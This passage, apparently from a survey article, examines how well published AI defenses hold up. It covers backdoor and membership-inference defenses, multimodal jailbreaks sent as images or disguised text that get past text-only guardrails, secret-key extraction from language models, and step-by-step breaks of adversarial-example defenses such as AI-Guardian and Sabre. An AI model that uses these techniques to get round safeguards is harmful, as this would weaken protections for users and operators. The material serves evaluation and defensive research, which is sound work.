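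The typical paper compared its defense with five or six others. Abad and colleagues also cite four papers that compared theirs with none. One of the four appeared at a security conference (NDSS) and three at machine-learning conferences (ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI), roughly in proportion to the number of papers from each type of conference.

The attacks were also similar. In most of them, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images, so a person looking through the training data could notice a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct and are harder to spot, but few designers tested against them. Only nine of the 183 papers reported any measure of how well hidden the attack was. Testing a defense against five attacks that all use visible patches and wrong labels arguably amounts to testing it against one.

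### What the papers measured

The two kinds of conference also differ in the results their papers report. A backdoor defense has to stop the trigger from working and keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs. Attack success rate measures how often the trigger still works, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the defended model gets right. The intervals below use the same formula as before.

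| Share of backdoor defense papers that | Security conferences | Machine-learning conferences | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| considered an adaptive attacker | 67% | 55% | +12 (−4 to +28) |
| reported attack success rate | 80% | 65% | +15 (+1 to +29) |
| reported clean accuracy | 39% | 48% | −9 (−25 to +7) |

The confidence interval for the gap in attack success rate only just excludes zero, and one borderline result out of three is weak evidence. Still, the pattern makes sense, because security researchers mostly want to know whether an attack succeeds, while machine-learning researchers have always cared about accuracy.

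Some of the numbers are missing for good reason. A paper on a defense that only detects poisoned models doesn't need to report clean accuracy and may report false alarms instead. But more than half of the papers in both groups left out clean accuracy, and without it a reader can't rule out that a defense removes the backdoor by badly damaging the model. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defense takes to run.

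### What happened on harder data

Wrecked models were common. Abad's team chose 16 published defenses with working public code and ran them on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and ImageNet-1K. They used five attacks and four model designs, and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. They also ran the defenses with no attack. Excluding two detectors that they analyzed separately, 2,798 runs finished, which took more than 170 days of computing time.

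Several defenses looked excellent on MNIST. PDB, for example, kept accuracy around 99% and attack success below 10%. The next table gives results for five defenses on the harder datasets when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data. The figures are averages over attacks and model designs.

| Defense | Venue | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy / attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy / attack success |
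|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | NeurIPS 2024 | 65% / 37% | no usable result |
| NAD | ICLR 2021 | 65% / 33% | 0.1% / 50% |
| Trap and Replace | NeurIPS 2022 | 55% / 18% | 15% / 3% |
| BadExpert | ICLR 2024 | 82% / 74% | 77% / 57% |
| Metasift | USENIX Security 2023 | 12% / 23% | 71% / 0.2% |

No defense worked well on both ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, NAD left the model no better than random guessing, which gives 0.1% accuracy with 1,000 categories. BadExpert preserved the model, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time. PDB was among the defenses that exceeded the ten-hour limit. Only Metasift did well on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100, which should be easier, it cut accuracy to 12%, and it lowered accuracy about as much when there was no attack.

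The reruns can't show whether security conferences test defenses harder than machine-learning conferences, so they don't justify crediting USENIX Security for Metasift. Only three of the 16 defenses came from security conferences. Besides Metasift, these were Reback, from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which reduced ImageNet-1K accuracy to 0.1%, and Neural Cleanse, which was one of the detectors.

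The results may also be too pessimistic. The team ran every defense with the default settings in its code, and they concede that this probably made several defenses look worse than they are. Someone protecting an ImageNet-sized model would tune the defense first. But tuning normally requires some idea of the attack, and a defender usually doesn't know whether there is a backdoor, let alone which kind. Most of the original papers found good settings by experiment and gave no clear method for choosing them in a new situation.

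The reruns were lenient in another respect. All five attacks were published ones, and none was designed specifically against these 16 defenses, so the tests were static. An adaptive attacker could only have done better. Two of the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on undefended ImageNet-1K models. The team left those two out of the ImageNet-1K results because stopping them would not have shown that a defense worked.

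A single number can hide all this. Abad and colleagues propose a score for how steady a defense is across datasets:

score = mean over experiments and datasets of | attack success rate − the defense's own average for that experiment |

A low score means that attack success stays about the same across datasets. Three defenses came close to the ideal score of zero: PDB, Trap and Replace, and I-BAU (ICLR 2022). PDB had no usable ImageNet-1K result, and the other two lost most or nearly all of their accuracy on that dataset. A defense that reduced every model to random guessing would get an almost perfect score.

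Chance can also make a defense look stronger than it is if its designer runs an experiment only once. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times with the same attack and model design, clean accuracy barely changed for most defenses, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

### Privacy defenses and a weak rival

A new defense can also look good because its designers compared it with a poor version of the alternative. This happened with privacy defenses at both security and machine-learning conferences.

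These defenses are meant to stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in a model's training data. The best-known protection is DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model and adds random noise. With enough noise, it provides a mathematical guarantee, but the noise makes the model less accurate. Other researchers have therefore proposed defenses that have no guarantee but, they claim, keep more accuracy while still resisting realistic attacks.

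*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defenses of this second kind. The defenses reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but none of the original evaluations had compared them with a version of DP-SGD that exceeded 80%. The designers had set DP-SGD's noise high enough for a reasonable privacy guarantee and then pointed out that it was inaccurate. Since their defenses offered no guarantee, the fair comparison was with DP-SGD at much lower noise, where its guarantee is worthless but its accuracy is competitive.

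Aerni and colleagues made that comparison and also changed the test. The standard test measures the share of all training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging at most one in 1,000 other records. This average can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. On a dataset of 50,000 records, a defense that revealed one patient's membership but protected everyone else perfectly would pass easily. Aerni and colleagues therefore measured the same share on records chosen to be especially exposed, such as mislabeled pictures, and adapted the attack to the defense where necessary.

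| Method | Venue | Records identified, standard test | Records identified, stronger test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | NDSS 2024 | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88% |
| SELENA | USENIX Security 2022 | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93% |
| RelaxLoss | ICLR 2022 | 2.2% | 74.1% | 89% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | baseline | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | baseline | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91% |
| No defense | none | 13.4% | 100% | 94% |

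Two of the three named defenses came from leading security conferences. HAMP scrambles the confidence scores a model attaches to its answers, because most membership attacks use those scores. But an attacker can ignore the scores and check only which answer the model gives for slightly altered copies of a picture. That change nearly tripled the number of records identified, even before the test focused on the most exposed ones. Other researchers had described this weakness in 2021, three years before HAMP appeared.

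SELENA failed in a subtler way. It trains many models on overlapping parts of the data and labels each record using only the models that were not trained on it. Its designers proved that this step leaks nothing about a record if the attacker queries that record alone. The proof does not cover near-duplicates. If the training data contains two almost identical pictures and one is mislabeled, the wrong label can leak into the final model through the other. The designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni's team found some in CIFAR-10.

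When Aerni's team pushed DP-SGD to nearly 92% accuracy, the stronger test identified 63% of the exposed records, and SELENA was both more private and more accurate. But up to about 91% accuracy, DP-SGD with sensible settings beat every defense meant to replace it. A reviewer could have asked for that comparison without knowing how to build an attack.

### Whose refusal was it?

Chatbots raise a different problem with baselines. Many companies put a guardrail, a filter that blocks requests it classifies as harmful, in front of a language model. The model itself is also trained to refuse such requests. Published results usually give only the total number of refusals, so if 90 out of 100 harmful requests are refused, the guardrail may have stopped all 90 or none of them.

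Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's. Anyone who runs the test can do this easily, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the request never reaches the model. The researchers counted the fixed messages first and then the model's own refusals. They used a guardrail called WildGuard with two open models that accept both text and images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each setting.

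- When the request arrived as an image, the guardrail blocked nothing, because it reads only text. Its share of the refusals was 0%.
- When the request arrived as disguised text, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 requests and the model refused another 34 to 44. The guardrail's share was 41% to 45%.
- When the researchers let the guardrail read the original request behind the disguise, it blocked 98, and its share was 99%.

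A real defender never sees the undisguised request, so the 99% is an artifact of the test. The mistake is easy to make because the most widely used benchmark for attacks of this type stores the plain and disguised requests in the same record, without marking which one a defense should see.

Letting a defense read the plain request during testing could greatly inflate a published result. For the defense ECSO, the biggest measured reduction in attack success was 63 points when it could read the plain request. When it read what an attacker would really send, the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The attack, the requests and the judge were the same both times, so exposing the problem would not have required a stronger attack.

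A long-standing way to check whether a guardrail helps is to run the same requests against the model without it. On one model with no defense, 60% of the harmful requests sent as images succeeded. Two text-only guardrails, tested separately, left the success rate at 59% and 61%. A third guardrail, which can read images, reduced it to 2%.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a system whose guardrail does nothing may still be safe because the model refuses on its own, though the guardrail's maker shouldn't get credit for that. They also checked the released code of four other test programs and found that the way these programs store requests could cause the same error, but they found no published figure that it had inflated.

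## Can other researchers rerun the tests?

Other researchers often can't rerun the tests, even when the code is public. The code may not start, or it may run and give different numbers from the ones in the paper. Surveys can therefore count three different things: papers with public code, papers whose code runs, and papers whose reported security result can be reproduced. Several teams have counted papers with public code, because that only takes reading. Fewer have tried running the code, which can take years of work.

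### From 612,495 papers to 46

One large attempt to run image defenses came from a project with a different goal. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break such defenses on their own. The researchers needed a large collection of working defenses for this, which they built in four steps.

1. They crawled 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted on arXiv in ten years, and used a simple statistical filter to find those about attacks on machine learning. Just over 10,000 remained.
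2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out 1,652 papers that might propose a defense. The team preferred false alarms to missed defenses at this stage.
3. They dropped papers with no link to public code and sorted the rest by hand. This left 211 papers that certainly proposed a defense, had code, and differed from one another.
4. They tried to run each of the 211 and gave up on most after a few hours. They got 46 to work.

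That is 22% of the defenses with public code. The drop from 1,652 to 211 is much weaker evidence about code release, because the team was also removing false alarms and near-duplicates. For example, dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training, and an attack on one would probably work on the others.

Most of the failures occurred because the code needed a version of a software library that was years out of date, or lacked instructions for installing it or training the model. Carlini, Rando and colleagues state in a footnote that they are not accusing these papers of any error. In many cases they could not set up the right software, which does not show that the defense itself is weak.

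Outside researchers who want to attack a defense will usually pick one whose code runs, so a defense with broken code will tend to have fewer reported breaks, even if it is no more secure.

The figure of 46 also counts defenses that ran, whether or not they gave the robust accuracy their designers had published.

### All three counts at four security conferences

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, did compare results. They collected 744 papers that used machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only some of these papers are about defenses for AI systems, and the group also includes work on password guessing and malware detection.

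The team searched for each paper's code, including on the authors' websites. They allowed up to an hour to get it working and up to ten hours to train a model. They counted a result as reproduced if the output came within 5% of the published figure.

| Conference | Papers | Code available | Code ran | Result came out again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 232 | 92 | 39 | 21 |
| CCS | 236 | 96 | 43 | 19 |
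| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 124 | 61 | 31 | 11 |
| NDSS | 152 | 49 | 19 | 8 |
| All four | 744 | 298 | 132 | 59 |

About 40% of the papers had code. Of that code, 44% ran and 20% gave the published result, so only 8% of all the papers passed every stage. No conference stands out, with shares ranging from 5% at NDSS to 9% at USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium.

Missing files and unspecified library versions caused much of the difficulty in rerunning the tests. One program printed only "DONE!" In another case, there were more than 70 files with no instructions, and every line of the main file was disabled.

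The 44% is probably too low for someone determined to attack a particular defense, who would spend more than an hour. A more worrying figure for defense papers is that only 17% of the code collections included a trained model. An attacker who has to retrain the model ends up attacking a slightly different one, and if the attack succeeds, the defense's designers can blame the retraining.

### Does artifact evaluation help?

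In 2020, USENIX Security became the first of the four to set up a committee to check artifacts. Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with public code before and after that year and found no statistically significant change (p = 0.068).

The test was weak because it compared seven yearly figures with three and pooled all four conferences, although only USENIX had a committee at the time. An improvement at USENIX alone could easily have disappeared in the average. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) also overstates the result, citing it as showing that committees improved neither the availability of code nor whether it worked. Olszewski's team ran the test only on availability. Code that had gone through evaluation seemed to run more often, but they had too few cases to test that.

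A second, larger study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu et al., 2025), collected 2,009 papers published between 2013 and 2023 at four smaller security conferences. About 29% of the papers had an artifact, 35% of the artifacts ran, and 3.9% of the papers had an artifact that the team counted as reproducible. The share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to half in 2023.

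Two of these conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had used artifact committees since 2017, so the team could compare code that went through evaluation with code that didn't. At ACSAC, evaluated code was more likely to run, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% interval). At WiSec, the interval ranged from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, which is compatible with no effect.

ACSAC's evaluators spent a month going back and forth with authors, who could fix problems in their code, while WiSec's evaluators tried the code and announced the outcome. The month of repairs plausibly made the difference, and the team concludes that ACSAC's committee does affect quality. But evaluation was voluntary, and authors with tidy code have more reason to volunteer, so some of ACSAC's advantage may have existed before the committee reviewed any code.

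A badge also doesn't guarantee that an artifact will run later. Olszewski's team tried 22 artifacts from ACSAC and WiSec that had the "Results Reproduced" badge, and 24% did not run. In some cases the authors had never released the data. At USENIX in 2022, evaluators gave the equivalent badge to 65 of 114 submissions. In an earlier study, the team followed the instructions for 19 papers from that year and agreed with the committee's badges on 15.

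Some researchers think committees should not attempt this kind of check. *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (De Viti and Pirelli, 2023) summarizes a discussion among computer systems researchers. The panel wanted evaluators to focus on making artifacts available and reusable, because verifying the claims takes more time than authors or evaluators have.

Newer figures suggest that artifact availability is fairly good. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) started from records of 2,268 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 1,916 had a usable link to an artifact, and only 24 downloads failed. However, 504 of the downloaded artifacts contained no source code, only material such as datasets or documents. The records may not cover every paper, so they can't be used to calculate a release rate, but they do show that an available artifact doesn't always include code.

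Rani mainly wanted to know whether the code is safe to run. Automated scanners flagged 611 of the 1,388 artifacts for code that loads data in a way that might let a malicious file take control. Many scanner warnings are harmless in context, but the number supports NeurIPS's advice to run authors' code in isolation.

### Machine-learning conferences

Code release has grown quickly at machine-learning conferences too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, another general AI conference. The share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The language model checked only whether the text mentioned a link, so a paper that linked to an empty repository would count as having public code.

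The timing of these improvements doesn't suggest that the conferences' reproducibility checklists caused them. At NeurIPS, which introduced its checklist in 2019, the share of papers with code grew by 5.0 points a year beforehand and 4.9 points a year afterwards. Coakley's team tracked seven kinds of documentation at five conferences and found that progress sped up after the new rules in only 15 of the 35 cases, slightly fewer than would be expected by chance. The exception was the description of hardware, which authors can provide in one sentence. Its yearly gain at NeurIPS rose from 0.8 points to 11.7.

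The team also estimates that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. That would be excellent news, but nobody reran those papers. The estimate multiplies the share of papers of each type by a success rate from an earlier study:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

Here 0.64 is the share of papers with both code and open data, and 0.27 is the share with open data only. The 86% success rate comes from reproducing six of seven papers, and its 95% interval runs from about 49% to 97%. The 33% rate comes from fifteen papers. Coakley and colleagues call the result highly uncertain.

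In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues took a random sample of 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025 and had an AI agent compare each one with its code. Authors had released code for 87. The agent could find the code behind every result it traced in only eight papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Many concerned missing code, which in a defense paper could well include the script that runs the attack. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the agent's findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect.

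Code release rates for backdoor defenses fall in the same range. Abad's team found that roughly 80% of the papers it audited had released their code.

AI agents have also greatly reduced the labor needed to run code. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 volunteers with coding agents examined 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days. Olszewski's 2023 study, by comparison, took about eight years of human labor. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that the volunteers verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and reproduced 266 papers (12%) in full. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

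These results are less reliable than the earlier ones. Volunteers chose their own papers, and an automated judge checked their work. The organizers' page, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, too little to retrain a large model. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a paper, much as it was for the image defenses that would not start.

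One machine-learning conference has built such agents into its own checks. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 74 figures and 59 tables that took the agents 6.34 hours of running time. Human reviewers compared the regenerated plots with the published ones and judged every plot from a run that finished within budget to be a good match. If agents can fix problems with old libraries this quickly, the obstacle that stopped Carlini's team should matter much less. But they would still be rerunning the defense paper's own attack, with whatever weaknesses it has.

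Reproductions that researchers write up as papers remain rare. The new NeurIPS track for them, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), accepted 16.

None of these counts include science journals. Coakley's team suggests adding them in later work, and until somebody does, there is no good basis for ranking journals against conferences.

### Language models that change under the same name

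Tests on language models bring further problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) covers 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at four security and four software-engineering conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as testing a model on data it may have seen in training. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.7% of those present.

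Every paper had at least one pitfall, but this is less serious than it sounds, because a pitfall counted even if it affected only part of a paper, and some are almost impossible to avoid. About half of the papers studied the security or safety of language models themselves, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding software bugs. In the first group, reviewers marked about 20% of the pitfalls as fully present, or just under two per paper. The failure to disclose pitfalls is the bigger concern, since readers can allow for a weakness they know about.

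The team ran four case studies to see how much damage the pitfalls do:

- **Leaked test data.** When 20% of the test data slipped into training, the F1 score of vulnerability detectors (a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms) rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Cut-off inputs.** About 49% of vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens, or word fragments, which is a common input limit. A model with that limit never sees the whole function it is judging.
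- **Training on a model's own output.** Models that wrote code got worse over successive generations of this.
- **Vague model names.** Different versions of a model with the same name gave very different results.

In 53 of the 72 papers, readers can't tell exactly which model was used. This is the most common obstacle to rerunning the tests and the one that matters most for defenses, but none of the papers discusses it.

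To measure the effect on security, Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret key with instructions to keep it confidential. They made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. Some of the models were open, meaning that anyone can download them. Distributors often compress open models to fit on smaller computers by storing their numbers with fewer bits.

| Model | What changed | Attack success rate |
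|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 version → January 2024 version | 4.6% → 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 version → August 2024 version | 1.0% → 0.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B, from one distributor | uncompressed → 2-bit | 18.2% → 69.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit | one distributor → another | 15.5% → 58.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, from one distributor | uncompressed → 2-bit | 6.1% → 1.6% |

These models are old now, but the differences are large enough to hide the effect of a defense. A team that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo without its defense on the January version and with the defense on the November version could report a 71% reduction in successful attacks even if the defense did nothing. Readers can't correct for the version with a simple rule, because the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo was easier to attack and the newer GPT-4o was harder. Compression also had mixed effects, as it weakened CodeLlama and seemed to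 help Llama 2.

Evertz's team rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech. The original paper identified the model only as GPT-4, so they tried three versions. One version caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%.

Even careful authors can't guarantee that others will be able to repeat a test on a commercial model, because the company that runs the model can update or withdraw it. Evertz's team could test only the versions OpenAI still offered. Once a version is gone, nobody can rerun the original experiment or try a better attack on the same target, so nobody can confirm or refute the published claim.

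Testing the defense on a successor model can't confirm or refute the original result. If an attack succeeds, the designers can say that the old model would have resisted it. If the attack fails, the new model may have stopped it rather than the defense, because vendors also harden their models against known attacks. As with guardrails, running the same attack without the defense at least shows whether the model or the defense stopped it.

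Authors can avoid most of this by using an open model and naming the exact file, including its compression. But the result may not carry over to the commercial systems people use. Evertz's team found that 47% of the papers drew conclusions about models they had not tested. A defense paper can test both kinds of model and report the version and date of each test, along with all of the model's answers. Others could then check whether the judge scored those answers correctly even after the company withdraws the model, though they could not try a new attack.

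## Did defenses for image classifiers survive after peer review?

Most of the image defenses that outsiders have seriously attacked failed. Image classifiers have the longest record of such attacks, largely from a small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Google for much of this period, took part in every attack described below, and in 2024 he said he had attacked over 30 published defenses. Attackers often pick defenses that look weak, so this record can't be used to estimate how often defenses fail in general, but it shows in detail what reviewers missed.

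### The nine defenses of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues studied nine papers accepted to ICLR 2018 whose defenses claimed to withstand a white-box attacker. They left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Because they chose the papers by a rule, they can't be accused of picking the weakest ones.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which makes an attacker's optimizer fail without making the model more robust. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each defense's designers had stated.

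| Defense | What it does | Tested on | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images that lie oddly far from their neighbors | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
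| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Redraws the image to look more typical | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Does the same with another kind of image generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on altered images | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on altered images made for an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

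The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the datasets and the limits on the attacker differ. Cascade adversarial training, for example, was tested with an ε half the usual size. The figures for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend exclude the adversarial training that their designers proposed adding. LID's designers told Athalye's team that they had not intended it as a defense, though their paper argued that attackers would find it hard to evade.

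Several designers considered stronger attacks on their defenses but decided they were infeasible without trying them. The paper on random resizing described an attack that averages over many random sizes and positions, but called it "computationally impossible." Athalye's team ran it, and accuracy fell from the reported 32.8% to zero. PixelDefend's designers ruled out an attack on the whole system because they expected the gradient to vanish in the long chain of computations. Athalye's team replaced the chain with a simple approximation and cut accuracy from 46% to 9%.

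The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used only a single-step attack, with the gradient from one random draw. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step broke the defense.

Only two papers' claims survived, and both were modest. The cascade adversarial training paper reported 16% accuracy under a strong attack, and Athalye's team could reduce that only to 15%. Ordinary adversarial training kept over 70% at the same ε and 47% at the usual ε. Thermometer encoding had reported 80% at the usual ε, so a reviewer in 2018 who trusted the reported figures would have preferred it to ordinary adversarial training, even though its claim later failed.

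### Thirteen more, with adaptive attacks included

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the exercise with thirteen defenses, six from ICLR, four from ICML and three from NeurIPS. One of them protected audio rather than images. This time the team selected defenses that each illustrated a different idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defense they selected, so they did not leave any out for withstanding their attacks. They broke all thirteen, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

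The defenses had been tested much better than earlier ones. By the team's estimate, the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) counted only three of the thirteen without an adaptive attack. The defenses' designers also knew about gradient masking, and some argued at length that their defenses were free of it, but Carlini writes that they were wrong in every case.

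Ten teams of designers each attacked their own defense using knowledge of how it worked, but still reported robustness it did not have. The reasons for these errors are more instructive than those from 2018.

Some attacks optimized the wrong quantity. One ICLR 2020 defense trains a separate detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. An attack that raises every score by 4 succeeds by that measure, because the wrong class now scores 7, but the right class scores 9 and the answer doesn't change. Tramèr's team instead optimized the gap between the two scores, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. They had expected this defense to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything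 right.

Other defenses relied on a quirk of existing attacks. "The Odds are Odd," from ICML 2019, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the model's scores shift too much. Standard attacks produce images whose classification is either unusually fragile or unusually confident, and the defense was good at detecting both. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr's team altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, even under added noise, and the defense caught none of the altered images.

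One failure came from faulty attack code. A NeurIPS 2019 paper tested two standard formulas for guiding an attack, which usually perform within a few percentage points of each other, but one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other over 32%. The gap made Tramèr's team suspicious, so they read the code and found that the attack used the raw size of the gradient, which can be minute, instead of the standard method of using only its direction for each pixel. The defense ran the same code internally to decide which images to reject. The team's own attack reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

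The k-Winners-Take-All defense, from ICLR 2020, was designed to destroy the gradient. The network keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so a tiny change to the image makes its output jump. The paper argued that if gradient attacks failed, weaker attacks would fail too, and it reported 50% accuracy when the method was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr's team averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of each image, which smoothed out the jumps and let their attack cut accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have kept over 40%, so adding the defense made the model weaker, as thermometer encoding did.

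The team used well-known techniques, and their attacks were generally simpler than the ones in the papers whose defenses they broke. This makes the 2020 result more worrying than the 2018 one, because the designers of the earlier defenses could fairly say that some of the attacks that beat them did not exist yet.

### AI-Guardian

All the defenses above came from machine-learning conferences. The next two passed review at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, years after Carlini's group released its 2019 guide.

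Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, turned a backdoor into a defense. The defender secretly chooses a trigger, which is a pattern that covers some of the pixels, and a secret reshuffling of the labels. Training teaches the model to label ordinary images correctly and to give the reshuffled label whenever the trigger is present. The deployed system then computes

g(x) = P⁻¹( f( t(x) ) )

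where t pastes the trigger onto the image x, f is the model, and P⁻¹ undoes the reshuffling. The attacker may study f but doesn't know t or P. Changes that fool f alone should therefore stop working once the trigger is in place.

AI-Guardian reportedly cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images dropped by only 0.9%. The designers acknowledged that the trigger had to stay secret. They tried existing tools for reconstructing backdoor triggers, which failed to recover it, and argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get it.

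But the threat model also let the attacker send images to the defended system and see its scores, and Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, used those scores to work out all the secrets:

1. **The covered pixels.** He sent an all-black image and then images with a single lit pixel. If lighting a pixel left the scores exactly the same, the trigger was covering it. For MNIST's 784 pixels this takes 785 queries.
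2. **The reshuffled labels.** These needed no queries. Training had taught the model to switch from each label to its secret partner when an image changed in a particular way, so that switch was unusually easy to cause.
3. **The pattern.** He searched for the pattern that made the public model's scores agree with those of the defended system, and could reuse the answers from the first step.

He tested each step on 100 models he trained himself, and it recovered the secret perfectly every time. Once he knew the secrets, a standard gradient attack cut robustness on the designers' own models from the claimed 98% to 8%, no better than having no defense.

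AI-Guardian broke the 2019 guide's rule that queries must not reveal a defender's secret. The defense depended entirely on a secret key, and the paper did not test whether an attacker could extract that key.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote all the attack code from Carlini's instructions. The ideas were Carlini's, and he thought he would have been faster alone. Still, GPT-4's ability to write the code suggests that the defense was not very hard to break.

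Carlini says he chose AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure," and the paper's results support him. Attacks reportedly succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image, which contains nearly all of an MNIST digit. They succeeded less than 30% of the time when every pixel could change by up to 2.0 on a 0-to-1 scale, although a change of 1.0 is enough to turn any image into any other. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time with a limit of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time with a limit of 1.0, although a larger limit can only help an attacker.

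The designers had released their code, commented on a draft of Carlini's paper and agreed that his attack worked.

### Sabre and the gray square

A year later the same conference accepted another image defense with impossible results. In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed filtering an image's frequencies to remove an attacker's changes and then reconstructing the image. They claimed this protected even against attackers with complete knowledge of the model.

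Anyone can check one of the paper's results without running code. Take a handwritten digit from MNIST, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.5. For any pixel value x in that range,

| x − 0.5 | ≤ 0.5

so the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5. A black pixel goes up by 0.5, a white one comes down by 0.5, and the rest have less far to go. Every digit in the dataset becomes the same plain gray square.

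The model has to give that square one label, whichever digit the image originally showed. If that label is "3," the model is right only about the images that used to be threes. With ten digits in roughly equal numbers, its accuracy is about 10%. A better attack might push accuracy lower, but no defense can do better than this. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out that Sabre's paper showed an accuracy above 60% at this perturbation limit.

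The 60% shows that the attacks in the paper were too weak to find a gray square, and there is no reason to trust the same attacks elsewhere. It doesn't measure how robust Sabre was at smaller limits.

The paper also reported one result in which the defended model was 83% accurate without an attack and 94% accurate under attack. Sabre's designers replied that it removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, in that case, an attacker would do better by leaving the image alone, which makes the attack a weak test of the defense.

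### One line at a time

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini's technical paper on Sabre, traces the results to a bug in the evaluation code. The code replaced Sabre's filter with an approximation when calculating gradients. Attackers use such approximations when a component has no usable gradient, but the filter had one. Carlini changed one line so that the attack used the real gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

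Diallo and Patras replied that the code they had released was incomplete. Their new version added a component, not described in the paper, that rounds pixel values. They said they had left it out of the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that the defense was still broken if the rounding made no real difference, and that the paper should have mentioned the rounding if the defense needed it.

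The new version had the opposite bug. Rounding really does lack a usable gradient, but this time the evaluation code did not approximate one. Carlini added the approximation, again by changing a single line, and broke the defense a second time.

The designers then said that this repair also needed adjusting to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks to ask for the code or at least a description, and received neither. He also asked the conference's program chairs for help, but after several exchanges he still had neither. He published his account on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference.

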